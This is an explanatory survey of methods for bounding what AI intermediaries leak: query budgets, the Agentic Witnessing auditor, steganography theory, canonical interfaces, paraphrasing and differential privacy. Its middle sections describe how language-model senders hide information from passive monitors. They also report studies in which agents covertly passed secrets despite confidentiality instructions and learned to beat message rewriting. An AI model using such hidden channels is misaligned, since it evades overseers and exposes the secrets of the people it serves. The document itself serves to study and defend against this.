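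An AI intermediary's explanation can usually leak more than its answer. "Plan A is riskier" carries 1 bit, but a paragraph of reasons could carry hundreds. If the model picked its reason from a list of 16 standard ones, the explanation would add only 4 bits.

### Repeated questions

In Shumailov and colleagues' version of the millionaires' problem, each fortune is a 32-bit integer, so there are about 4.3 billion possibilities. If Alice can enter false figures, she can start with one in the middle of the range, and the answer eliminates half of the possible values for Bob's fortune. She can then repeat this with the middle of the remaining range. After 10 comparisons about 4.2 million values remain, and after 32 Alice knows Bob's exact fortune, even though each answer stayed within its limit of 1 bit.

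*RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general limit. An exchange of T questions, each with N possible answers, reveals at most T × log₂ N bits. The proof adds up the information one step at a time. A question reveals nothing new, because the person asking it worked only from what they could already see. Each answer adds at most log₂ N bits.

This is true even if each question depends on the earlier answers, or if some answers are wrong. But it requires that the questioner has no other source of information about the secret during the exchange. Anything they received beforehand counts separately.

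How close an attacker gets to the limit depends on the questions. Smith compared the search by halves with checking a password, where each question is "Is it exactly this?" A single question of either kind leaks 1 bit by the min-entropy measure. But 32 questions in the search by halves identify a random 32-bit number with certainty, while 32 password checks distinguish only 33 cases and leave the attacker with a 1 in 130 million chance of guessing it.

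The parties can't rely on the other side asking poor questions, so they have to limit the number of queries as if every question were chosen to extract as much as possible. How much leaks depends on both the number of questions and the size of each answer. In attacks on several language models, Kaneko and Baldwin (*Bits Leaked per Query*, 2025) found that halving the information in each response roughly doubles the number of queries the attacker needs.

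Enforcing a budget also requires a running count of the questions each party has asked. The model should retain nothing between runs, so the software around it should keep this count, and the count has to survive a restart.

### Agentic Witnessing

Agentic Witnessing, a system published in April 2026, combines a short list of answers with a query budget. It has three participants. The prover owns private data, such as a codebase. The verifier wants to check something about the data. The auditor is a language model agent that runs inside a TEE, searches the data and answers the verifier's questions.

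The verifier is also an AI agent. It breaks a broad question, such as whether a codebase implements the system described in a paper, into simple true-or-false ones. Hard-coded software around the auditor allows only four verdicts: true, false, unsure and error. Each reply therefore carries at most 2 bits, and a budget of 40 questions limits a session to 80 bits.

The auditor also keeps a signed record that ties its answers to the files it read. The verifier can use attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running, to check that it is dealing with the agreed auditor.

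The developers tested the system on the public codebases of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. They asked five questions about each codebase: whether it implemented what the paper described, whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from it, whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

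When given the right paper, the system judged that the code implemented it in 18 of 21 cases, partly implemented it in two, and did not implement it in one. It found good evidence for the results in 19 cases. The developers looked into the five unexpected answers and thought they were correct. One repository contained the project's name but lacked its main components.

As a negative control, they then gave the verifier the wrong paper, chosen at random from the other 20. All 42 answers to the first two questions were correctly "no". The other three questions were about the code alone, so changing the paper shouldn't have affected the answers, but about three in ten changed. The system seems good at spotting an obvious mismatch but much less consistent when it has to make a judgement.

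The developers also compared the verdicts with those of Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the code. The two disagreed on 11 of the 105 answers, none of them about the first two questions. Their agreement on the rest is weaker support than it seems, because the tool used the same underlying model and had access to the verdicts it was checking.

None of these tests measured leakage, though one question in the system's audit of its own codebase was whether anyone had tried to find out how much information could be extracted. The system answered that someone had, but that the attempt was low quality. An earlier self-audit was more useful because it revealed that the draft paper described a query limit the developers hadn't yet built.

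They also used Tamarin, a tool for checking cryptographic protocols, to prove that the verifier never obtains the private data. But their model of the protocol treats the data as a single item that the verifier either has or doesn't have, so it can't detect information that leaks gradually through the answers.

The tests also ran in the less private of two modes. In the local mode, a smaller model with published weights runs inside the TEE, and the material it reads stays there. In the remote mode, the auditor sends what it reads to a more capable model on someone else's servers (Gemini 3 Pro in the tests). The model's provider then receives the files, and the 80-bit limit applies only to what the verifier receives. The prover supplies the account for the remote service, so any confidentiality agreement it already has with the provider applies. The developers called this arrangement a significant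 compromise. Their test computer also had no suitable TEE, so they emulated one.

### What eighty bits can reveal

Eighty bits can't carry a 256-bit encryption key. Even with perfectly chosen answers, an attacker's chance of guessing a random key rises by a factor of at most 2⁸⁰, from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to 1 in 2¹⁷⁶, which is still negligible. Eighty bits are also too few to copy a large codebase.

But this protection covers only a single session. Four sessions could release up to 320 bits in total, more than enough for the key, and two verifiers who share their answers have twice the budget of one. A budget that resets for each session or each new customer doesn't limit the total. Keeping the budget small may also be hard. Seven of the 21 test audits used more than 40 questions, and the longest used 54, which could release up to 108 bits.

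The 80-bit figure also counts only the verdicts. In the self-audit, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds, and the slowest needed the most searching. If a verifier can distinguish four response speeds for each of the four verdicts, there are 16 possible results and the limit doubles to 4 bits per question. The signed record is also an output, although it's hard to learn much from its cryptographic fingerprint unless you can already guess the data behind it.

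Small secrets fit within the limit. A nine-digit Social Security number has at most 30 bits of entropy, so a compromised auditor could pass on two in a session and have 20 bits left over. An honest auditor that answers only true or false gives away at most 40 bits, but these could settle 40 separate questions, such as whether a company is about to run out of money or has lost its largest customer. Forty answers about how the code is formatted would count the same toward a limit in bits.

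Gao and colleagues' main experiment gives some idea of what a good questioner can learn. For each of 200 machine-learning papers, they gave a model only the problem the paper addressed. The model then had to work out the paper's main idea by asking questions that a second model, which had been given the paper, answered with yes, no or unknown. Three other models scored the guesses from 1 to 10.

GPT-5.4 scored 1.7 before asking any questions and about 5.8 after asking 30, whose answers can reveal at most 48 bits in total. Three weaker models reached about 4.2 after the same number of questions. When they could choose from questions suggested by several models, including GPT-5.4, they reached 5.2 to 5.3.

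Knowing what to look for also helped. In another test, the models received a list of 20 to 42 possible approaches that included the right idea. Those that asked about it typically did so within their first three to six questions. A competitor with a shortlist of what Alice might be working on is in a similar position and may need only a few answers.

*Priced Guidance* (2026) quantifies this advantage. If a model can reach an idea with K bits of guidance on average, it would have produced the idea unaided with a probability of at least 1 in 2ᴷ. So an idea the model would reach unaided once in a billion tries needs at least about 30 bits of guidance on average. Eighty bits are far too few to give away a random key, but they may be enough to give away a business plan that an informed rival could half guess.

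The parties can therefore get more protection by restricting the questions as well as counting them. Agentic Witnessing suggests an extension in which the prover approves each question before the auditor answers it. The prover could then reject a question about the company's finances during an audit of its code, even if the budget had plenty of bits left.

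## Can someone reading the messages rule out hidden information?

Parties who want reasons as well as a one-word verdict have to accept free text, where counting the permitted answers gives little protection. They might have someone read every message before it reaches the recipient. A reader who changes no messages and doesn't know the secrets behind them is a passive monitor. Such a monitor can catch a model that openly mentions a diagnosis, but certifying that a message hides nothing is much harder.

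### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the problem as a story about two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through trustees who work for the warden, and the warden insists on reading everything. The prisoners accept these terms because they have no other way to communicate. They succeed if one can tell the other something without making the warden suspicious. Simmons called this hidden means of communication a subliminal channel.

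The prisoners need steganography, which hides the fact that there is a secret message. Encryption would hide only the message's content, so the warden would see that the letter was in code and punish them both.

With an AI intermediary, the monitor is the warden. One prisoner is the intermediary, or whoever has tampered with it, and the other is a recipient who wants more than the agreed output.

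### Two definitions of undetectable

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Let P_C(m) be the probability of message m when the sender is hiding nothing, and P_S(m) its probability when the sender is hiding something. The relative entropy between the two, added up over all possible messages, is

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(m) log₂ [P_C(m) / P_S(m)]

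D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a hiding scheme ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero. Against a perfectly secure scheme, a warden who studies the message does no better than one who guesses without looking at it.

When D is above zero, it limits how well the warden can do. If he never accuses an innocent prisoner, he misses a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^−ε. At ε = 0.1 bits, he misses at least 93% of them. But over 100 independent messages of this kind, his minimum chance of missing the scheme falls to 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand. The warden may therefore catch an imperfect scheme if the prisoners use it often enough, but he can never catch a perfect one this way.

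The definition depends on an accurate description of ordinary messages. Cachin points out that a string of random bits would count as perfectly secure if prisoners normally sent each other random bits, but a real warden would not allow them to.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, define security by what a warden with limited computing power can work out. The warden plays a game:

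1. He draws as many ordinary messages from the channel as he likes.
2. He then gets access to a second source. It either hides texts of his own choosing in its messages or ignores those texts and sends ordinary messages.
3. He guesses which kind of source it is.

The warden's advantage is the difference between how often he answers "hiding" when the source is hiding something and how often he does when it isn't. A scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden with realistic computing power. The test is demanding because the warden chooses the hidden texts, so he knows exactly what he is looking for.

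Cachin's perfect security holds even against unlimited computing power. The definition by Hopper and colleagues is weaker but much easier to satisfy. They proved that secure schemes exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already assumes they exist. The proof also requires ordinary messages to vary enough that, at each step, every possible continuation has a probability below one half.

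Language models' output varies enough to leave room for hidden information. Zamir's *Excuse me, sir?* (2024) gives a method for hiding any chosen content in a model's response so that nobody without a secret key can distinguish it from an ordinary response. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of frontier agents conveyed a finding 98.8% of the time, against 25% by chance, even though they were told to keep it confidential and were screened by a monitor.

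### Watching the recipient instead

Both definitions compare messages with ordinary ones, but nobody knows exactly what ordinary messages from a language model look like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for the reasoning that models write out before answering. To collect samples of reasoning without hidden information, you would already need to know which reasoning had none. Normal style also differs from one model to the next.

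One proposed test compares how much a message improves two readers' performance on a task. One is a receiver that may know a hidden code, and the other is a sentinel, an equally capable model that doesn't know it. If the message helps the receiver more, the difference is the steganographic gap. In a coin-tracking task, the gap, scaled to a maximum of 1, was about zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model, 0.92 when only the receiver had learnt the code words, and 0.29 when the sentinel knew some of them.

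This avoids the need for a reference distribution, but it's hard to apply to an AI intermediary. The auditor must run the receiver on the message and observe its decisions, and a party who secretly held a code would be unlikely to agree to that. The auditor must also choose a task that depends on the hidden information. In another experiment, the same partly encoded text showed almost no gap when the task was to answer a question, but a large one when the task was to detect remarks about being tested.

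### What the monitor can't know

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that even knowing exactly what ordinary messages look like isn't enough to rule out hidden information. The monitor in the proof is given the probability of each secret, how an honest sender would behave, what the receiver does with each message and which attacks to suspect. It is also given the exact probability of every message the actual sender produces, so a small sample can't mislead it. The only thing it isn't given is which secret lies behind which message. This is realistic, because telling the monitor would disclose the secret.

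Such a monitor can establish only a range for the leakage. If all it can check is how often each message occurs, the leakage could be anywhere from zero up to

G = max I(S; Z)

where S is the secret, Z is the message, and the maximum is over every way of pairing secrets with messages that fits the known frequencies. Every value in the range belongs to some possible sender. If the secret is a fair coin toss and the sender uses one message two-thirds of the time and another one-third, the leakage is somewhere between 0 and 0.46 bits. For two independent rounds, the maximum is 1.10 bits, which is more than twice as much. It is 1.39 bits if the sender sees both secrets before writing anything.

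The monitor could also check that the sender is doing its job. In Pandey and colleagues' main example, a sender reads an incident record and tells a receiver which of 16 equally likely routes the incident should take. The record also contains a private bit that is unrelated to routing and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each message contains the route and one extra binary digit. The honest sender picks that digit at random, while the leaking sender's digit always matches the private bit.

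| | Honest sender | Leaking sender |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents routed correctly | All | All |
| How often each message occurs for each route | Identical | Identical |
| Total leakage about the record | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Leakage about the private bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Four bits are unavoidable, since the receiver has to learn which of the 16 routes to use. The fifth is the entire private bit, which the monitor cannot detect even if it knows the correct route for every incident or can watch what the receiver does. For an AI intermediary, the route corresponds to the verdict, and the fifth bit corresponds to any free choice in how the model words it.

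An auditor who knew the private bit could do better, correctly identifying which of the two senders wrote a single message 75% of the time. But this auditor would hold the secret that the arrangement is meant to protect. If the sender and receiver share a secret key, even an auditor who knows the secret behind every message can miss the leak.

The range shrinks to a single value only if every possible state of the task determines either all the other private information, so there is nothing left to leak, or the message, so the sender has no choice about what to write. A contract or a patient record will almost always contain something private beyond the answer, so the parties have to remove the sender's choice, for instance by re-running the model with a fixed seed or by permitting only one message for each answer.

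Pandey and colleagues also ran an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They wrote 64 synthetic incident records, covering 16 routes with four administrative variants each, and derived a private bit from each record's variant. The model had to state the fault domain and severity, which together identify the route, and add a short summary without disclosing the administrative details. Even the honest sender disclosed at least one of those details in 18.8% of its messages.

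They then tested senders designed to leak, which someone could deploy only by controlling the software that runs the agent. One let an outsider read the private bit in all 8,192 test rounds. It routed 98.6% of incidents correctly, against the honest sender's 98.9%, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it rated a leaking message as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 50%. Monitors that looked for odd structure, spelling or word choice scored 49% to 50%.

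A monitor that knew exactly how this sender worked scored 64.5% on single messages and 97.2% on batches of 16. So knowing the attack helps a lot, provided the attack changes how often each message occurs. Another sender almost exactly preserved those frequencies but still revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds. The informed monitor scored 54% on batches of its messages.

### Forcing every message into a standard form

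Pandey and colleagues propose a canonical interface as the remedy, which lets only standard forms through. In the experiment, a simple program read the fault domain and severity from the model's text, discarded the text and sent on a fixed string for that route. If it couldn't find a valid route, it sent "REJECT". The program had no access to the private record, so nobody had to trust it with secrets.

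The receiver had been using only the route, so its decisions, including the wrong ones, stayed the same. The outsider, who had previously read the private bit correctly every time, now read it correctly 49.95% of the time.

Total leakage is at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of standard forms. With 16 permitted messages, the limit is 4 bits. The tested interface had 17 because of the rejection message, which raises the limit to 4.09 bits.

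A limit on the total doesn't settle what those bits are about, since a sender could give up on routing and use all 4 to describe the patient. Pandey and colleagues therefore also bound the leakage beyond the task. When the sender picks the correct route, the standard message contains the route and nothing else. Extra information can get through only when the message differs from the correct one. If this happens with probability ε and there are K standard forms, the leakage about everything else in the record is at most

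h₂(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

where h₂(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For a private attribute that is equally likely to be present or absent whatever the route, there is a tighter limit of 2ε. In the test, the leaking sender misrouted 115 of 8,192 incidents, or 1.4%, so the standard messages revealed at most 0.028 bits about the private bit. Anyone trying to guess the bit from them would be right between 48.6% and 51.4% of the time.

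These limits hold for any sender, including one that shares a secret key with the receiver. A sender can leak more only by making more mistakes, and the parties can measure those mistakes, whereas the passive monitor had nothing comparable to measure.

The guarantee is much weaker for rarer facts. The general formula gives 0.163 bits in this test, about twice the entropy of the one-in-a-hundred diagnosis mentioned earlier, so it doesn't rule out that the messages fully reveal such a diagnosis.

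The limit on leakage beyond the task also requires a correct answer to compare the output with. An incident has a correct route, but "which plan is riskier?" may have no agreed answer. In that case nobody can measure the error rate ε, and the parties have only the limit on total leakage. They could estimate ε from practice cases with known answers, but the proof concerns the error rate in real use, and a model that recognised the practice cases could behave differently on them.

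*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a sender can convey information through its choice between acceptable answers. If four answers are equally valid and no fixed rule chooses between them, the choice can carry up to 2 bits, however short the answers are. The order of the metadata, interchangeable names for the same setting, and timing can also carry information if the interface doesn't fix them. A canonical interface has to standardise everything the recipient can observe, including the choice between equally good answers.

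The experiment covered one small model, one artificial task and one private bit. The proofs apply to larger models too, but the figure of 0.028 bits depends on the error rate, which would differ for another model or a harder task. The researchers leave it to future work to study senders that adapt over a longer exchange. The method does not cover receivers who need free text.

### Rewriting the message

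Those who need free text can have someone reword it to disrupt hidden signals. Postal censors did this during the Second World War. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The change had destroyed whatever the original phrase was meant to signal.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested a modern version. They hid random messages in a model's answers by six methods, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, and checked how often the messages could still be recovered. In most of the tests, the stronger GPT-4 wrote the answers. Roger and Greenblatt chose the weaker model to paraphrase because a model that could read a hidden message might also preserve it.

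Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden content to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 100-token explanation would carry a little over 1 bit, far below the theoretical limit of 1,661 bits. Paraphrasing reduced the quality of worked solutions to maths problems only slightly, but paraphrased answers to open-ended questions did 8% worse when a judge compared them with reference answers.

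But Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte covers only the six methods they tried, and a better method might get more through. They excluded messages built to hijack the paraphraser, which an intermediary that reads hostile documents might well produce. They also describe choices that a weaker model can't safely change. It may be unable to find another example of the same idea, or to determine whether two steps in a program can be swapped.

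Even a perfect paraphraser would leave something behind. Motwani and colleagues prove in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) that what can still get through is limited by the semantic entropy, which is the uncertainty about what a message will mean, ignoring how it is worded. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) turns this into a sum. Let Y be the secret, Z the message, Π(Z) its paraphrase, M its meaning and X what everyone already knows. Then

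I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; Π(Z) | X) + the part that paraphrasing removes

and the part that survives, I(Y; Π(Z) | X), is at most H(M | X). The proof assumes that the paraphraser responds only to the meaning of the message and never sees the secret.

If the model picks one of 16 possible reasons, rewording its message can remove a signal in the phrasing, but not the 4 bits that the choice of reason can carry. A canonical interface has the same kind of limit, but the parties can count the meanings on its list. Nobody can count the possible meanings of a page of free text, so the parties can't calculate how many bits the choice of meaning could carry. A paraphraser could change the meaning too, but Motwani and colleagues note that this can damage the task. It may also be impossible to tell whether the sender chose a meaning for the task or as a signal.

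Training can improve a paraphraser, but what it learns depends on the goal. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reduce the steganographic gap in their coin-tracking task, and the model almost eliminated the gap. It made the hidden content readable to the sentinel, but the receiver could still use as much of that content as before. This is useful to someone monitoring a model's reasoning, but it would not protect Alice if the content was her secret and the receiver was Bob.

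Repeated exchanges are harder to protect. Dineen and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the messages in their experiment. This disrupted communication between agents that had already learnt to understand each other, but when the model rewrote every message from the first exchange on, all three pairs tested still learnt to pass on the secret. The agents had up to 60 rounds to practise and were told after each one whether the receiver had guessed correctly. In the games without rewriting, a receiver with no memory of earlier rounds did little better than chance. These results are another reason for an intermediary to answer only once.

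## Can differential privacy limit what the text reveals?

Rewording a message removes some hidden signals, but nobody can calculate how much the remaining text reveals. In tests from *InferPriv* (2026), a privacy-aware prompt stopped GPT-6.1-Sol from stating users' sensitive details outright, but the measured rate of leakage by inference stayed between 21% and 25%. Differential privacy provides a provable limit on leakage, including in free text. It adds randomness so that changing one protected part of the input changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor.

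### The definition

Let M be a program that makes random choices, and let x and x′ be two inputs that differ in one protected record, such as one person's row in a table. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

At ε = 0 the record has no effect on the output, which is noninterference for that record. At ε = 0.1 the record can change the probability of an output by about 11%, and at ε = 10 by a factor of 22,000. An observer's odds on what the record contains can shift by the same factor. Several of the methods below use ε = 10, at which someone who starts out 50% sure of a guess about the record could become 99.995% sure. This is a worst case, and the real leakage may be far smaller.

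Differential privacy limits what every output can reveal, however unlikely that output is. A limit on average bits allowed Alice, who has 9 million, to learn Bob's exact fortune one time in ten, but a small ε would rule that out.

Many methods use a weaker version that adds a small number δ, typically between one in a thousand and one in a million, to the right-hand side. Zhang (2026) points out in *From One Query to Many* that this allows a program to release a whole document word for word with probability δ.

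### Randomised response

A survey method from 1965 happens to meet the definition. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it for an embarrassing yes-or-no question:

1. The respondent flips a coin in private.
2. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully.
3. If it lands heads, they flip again, and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the ratio for the answer "no" is also 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

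An observer who beforehand thought "yes" and "no" equally likely can be at most 75% confident after one answer. If the question is whether a patient has a diagnosis shared by 1% of patients, a "yes" raises the observer's estimate from 1% to 2.9%. The noisy answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information, while an answer without noise could carry 1 bit.

The coins make a quarter of the answers wrong, but the survey is still useful because the researchers are studying a group. If a share p of people would truthfully say "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so the researchers can estimate p from the answers they get. With 1,000 respondents, the coins add an error of only about 3 percentage points.

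Each further answer weakens the protection. *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) sets out the basic composition theorem, under which the ε values of separate answers about the same record add up. The query budget in Agentic Witnessing allows 40 questions. If each were answered by randomised response with an ε of ln 3, the combined ε would be 40 × ln 3, or about 44, and the observer's odds could shift by a factor of up to 3⁴⁰, about 12 billion billion.

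How much harm this does depends on whether the questions concern the same fact. If the 40 questions concern unrelated facts, the observer's confidence about any one of them still can't rise from 50% to more than 75%. But if they all concern the same fact and the respondent flips new coins each time, the majority answer is right more than 99.9% of the time.

### Why no useful release can rule out every inference

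The parties might want a stronger promise, that nobody will learn anything about a person from the output that they couldn't have learnt without it. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed this goal for databases in 1977. In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2006) proved that no useful release can meet it.

Suppose people's exact heights are secret and a database releases the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody already knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can now work out Gross's height, which neither the hint nor the averages would have revealed alone. Deleting Gross's record wouldn't help, because this works even if she isn't in the database.

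The general proof uses the release as an encryption key. A useful release must contain bits the recipient couldn't have predicted. Somebody who knows the data can encrypt any secret with those bits and hand over the result as a hint. The hint is useless by itself, but anyone who also sees the release can decrypt it.

The same thing can happen with a one-word verdict. If Alice knows from elsewhere that Bob's plan is riskier only if he has lost his main supplier, she can infer from "B is riskier" that he has lost it.

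Dwork therefore replaced the absolute promise with a relative one, in which any disclosure must be almost as likely without a person's data as with it. Dwork (2011) illustrates the difference with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen even if Mary had stayed out of the study, so taking part did not harm her. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly argues that comparing an observer's beliefs before and after a release would count every general finding as a privacy violation.

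### When the secret is the whole input

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, addresses the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. This approach suits a hospital that contributes thousands of patient notes, because no single note should affect the answer much. It works poorly for two negotiators, because Bob brings only one business plan and the answer is supposed to depend on it.

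A bound in Zhang's survey shows how badly. Suppose somebody looks at one output and tries to tell which of two neighbouring inputs produced it. Let α and β be the probabilities of the two possible mistakes. If the program is ε-differentially private, then

α + e^ε β ≥ 1

The protected record can also be Bob's entire plan. If two versions of the plan call for opposite verdicts, and the intermediary is wrong equally often on both, it must be wrong with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^ε). At ε = ln 3, at least one verdict in four is wrong. To reduce the errors to one in a hundred, ε must be at least ln 99, or about 4.6. An observer who considered the two versions equally likely before seeing the verdict can then be 99% confident which one Bob submitted. Adding more noise would protect Bob better but make the verdict less reliable.

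Yao's standard avoids this conflict by accepting whatever the agreed function reveals. Dwork notes in a footnote that in secure computation, "privacy is abandoned" if the function gives a secret away. Differential privacy, by contrast, restricts the answer as well as the process. For an intermediary, it is therefore most useful when a party brings many records, or when the input contains details that the answer doesn't need.

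### Secrets in the training data

Much of the work on differential privacy for language models protects their training data. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) traces one branch of this work to private prediction, which Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman formalised. In private prediction, users never see the model's weights, and the interface makes each prediction differentially private. The usual construction trains several models on separate parts of the private data, has them vote and adds noise to the result, so that no single record can change it much.

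SubMix and PMixED apply differential privacy to text by mixing the private models' token probabilities with those of a public model. Each token uses some of the privacy budget. With a fixed budget, PMixED has to stay closer to the public model for longer texts, so the private data contributes less.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own method uses less noise where the models agree. They divide the private records into 128 overlapping subsets, so that each record is in exactly half of them, and adapt a copy of a small public model to each subset. One subset, picked at random, is the secret. For each token, all 128 copies vote. If they agree, the vote reveals nothing about which subset is the real one, and the method adds no noise. If they disagree, it adds noise in proportion. The mutual information between the secret S and the whole text of T tokens then satisfies

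I(S; Y₁, …, Y_T) ≤ bT

where b is the budget per token. With the smallest budget they tested, a million tokens reveal at most 0.0003 bits about which subset it was. Somebody trying to guess whether a given record was in the subset would be right at most 51.08% of the time, against 50% by chance.

The model kept 74% of the improvement from training on the private data. In a comparison at equal levels of protection, the method kept 98% of the benefit available without noise, and PMixED kept at most 56%. These tests used Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 small, a very old model.

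The guarantee also doesn't stop the system from writing out memorised text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted test phrases in the data and made some of the copies memorise one. The system wrote out the phrase at about the same rate whether or not the real subset's copy had memorised it. An observer couldn't tell where the phrase came from but could still read it, which would be little protection if the phrase were Bob's lowest acceptable price.

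Differential privacy is also poorly suited to secrets that appear in many documents, as company secrets often do. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) presents an alternative for organisations whose staff are each allowed to see only some of the files. It trains two models on separate sets of files and combines them so that a word gets a high probability only if both models give it one.

They measure how exposed a token t is by comparing the two models' probabilities for it:

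exposure = [p₁(t) / p₂(t)] ÷ typical ratio

The typical ratio is the geometric mean of p₁/p₂ over the whole vocabulary. To combine the models, DOMBA first divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean. For each token, it then takes the smaller of the two results, or an average close to the smaller one, and scales these values to add up to 1. If one model has learnt the code name of a secret project and the other hasn't, the combined model gives the name roughly the same probability as the second model does.

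Let D be the average factor, again a geometric mean, by which the two models disagree about a token. A token's exposure in the combined model, compared with either original, is at most √D when DOMBA takes the smaller value and at most 2√D when it uses the harmonic mean. Segal and colleagues prove that no way of combining the models can guarantee a bound below √D. The guarantee is strong when the models agree about most tokens, because D is then close to 1.

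The method assumes that no secret appears in both sets of files. The parties also can't choose D in advance, and the limit applies to one token at a time. Quality seems to suffer little, since Segal and colleagues report results comparable to those of unprotected models. However, the method requires running two models and extra training for each level of access.

DOMBA is poorly suited to comparing two parties' secret plans. One of its models could be trained on Alice's files and the other on Bob's, but the comparison depends on facts that only one of the models was trained on, and DOMBA's way of combining the models is designed to suppress those facts. DOMBA, PMixED and PMixED's successor also do nothing to protect a plan that someone pastes into the prompt.

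### Secrets in the prompt

An intermediary normally receives its secrets in the prompt. One of the earlier ways to protect them was private in-context learning. In-context learning means showing a model worked examples before asking it a question. In the private version, a model first uses differential privacy to write artificial examples based on the real ones, and only the artificial ones go into the final prompt. Any number of questions can follow without further privacy loss, because processing a differentially private output can't weaken its guarantee unless the private data is used again.

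The protection covers one real example among many. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, say that most earlier methods of private text generation could produce only a handful of texts, or only short and tightly constrained ones. Their own system writes hundreds of tokens based on a set of B private documents:

1. For each new token, the model runs once without any private document and once with each of the B documents.
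2. For each document, the system calculates how much the document changed the score of every possible token, and cuts any change larger than C down to C.
3. It averages these changes and adds them to the scores from the run without documents.
4. It picks the next token at random according to the new scores, from a shortlist that depends only on the run without documents.

The model has already learnt grammar and general knowledge in public, so the method spends its privacy budget only on what each document adds. For a text of up to T tokens, the total privacy cost is

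ρ = TC² / (2B²τ²)

where τ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is. The measure ρ belongs to a variant of differential privacy and converts into ε and δ.

In a test with hospital discharge summaries at ε = 10, InvisibleInk's texts scored about 71% to 74% for similarity to real ones, using 8 to 16 model runs per token. The best earlier method needed 64 to 128 runs to score 70% to 72%. The small model used in the test scored 68.6% without any private documents, so the documents added only a few points.

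The formula also shows why the method is of little use to a negotiator. The privacy loss is proportional to 1/B², so with one document instead of seven, the same settings give 49 times the privacy loss. Bringing it back down would require making C seven times smaller, and the text would then hardly reflect the document.

Methods for retrieval systems, which search a collection and put the relevant documents into the prompt, also protect one document among many. In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang and Wang (2026) have the model write a separate answer from each document, use differential privacy to choose the most frequent keywords, and write the final answer from those keywords alone. The model loses context and may make up more. Zhang reads the results as showing that this method beats using no documents when ε is about 2 or higher per answer.

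That figure is for one answer. Zhang calculates that at ε = 10 per answer, the guarantee for 100 answers is ε = 1,000. A patient with 20 records in the collection has a guarantee of only ε = 200 even for a single answer. Showing the user the source documents removes the protection. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) controls the total by giving each document its own budget and retiring the document once that budget is used up. The paper reports useful answers to hundreds of questions at a total ε of about 10, but the most relevant documents are retired first.

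Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, come closer to what an intermediary needs, because their method works on a single document. It protects chosen words within the document, such as names and dates, while the rest can influence the output freely:

1. A separate program labels the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as people, places and dates.
2. For each new token, the model runs once with all the sensitive words hidden and once with each group visible.
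3. The system blends each group's token probabilities with those from the hidden version, using as much of the group's version as a preset limit on the difference allows.
4. It averages the blends and picks the next token at random from the result.

With m groups, this takes m + 1 runs per token. Each group gets its own ε, which grows with the length of the text.

Thareja and colleagues tested the method by rewriting court judgments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An attacker who knew everything except one group of sensitive words had to pick the right words from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity measures how poorly the protected model predicts the original document, where 1 means perfect prediction. DP-Prompt and DP-Decoding are older methods that limit or flatten the model's token probabilities without singling out sensitive words.

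| Method | Perplexity | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.03 | 63% |
| Sensitive words deleted beforehand | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |
| DP-Prompt, high randomness | 8.44 | 29% |
| DP-Decoding, strictest setting | 14.15 | 16% |

DP-Fusion is far better than the older methods, but hardly better than deleting the sensitive words. Thareja and colleagues expect its advantage over deletion to be larger for documents with more sensitive content.

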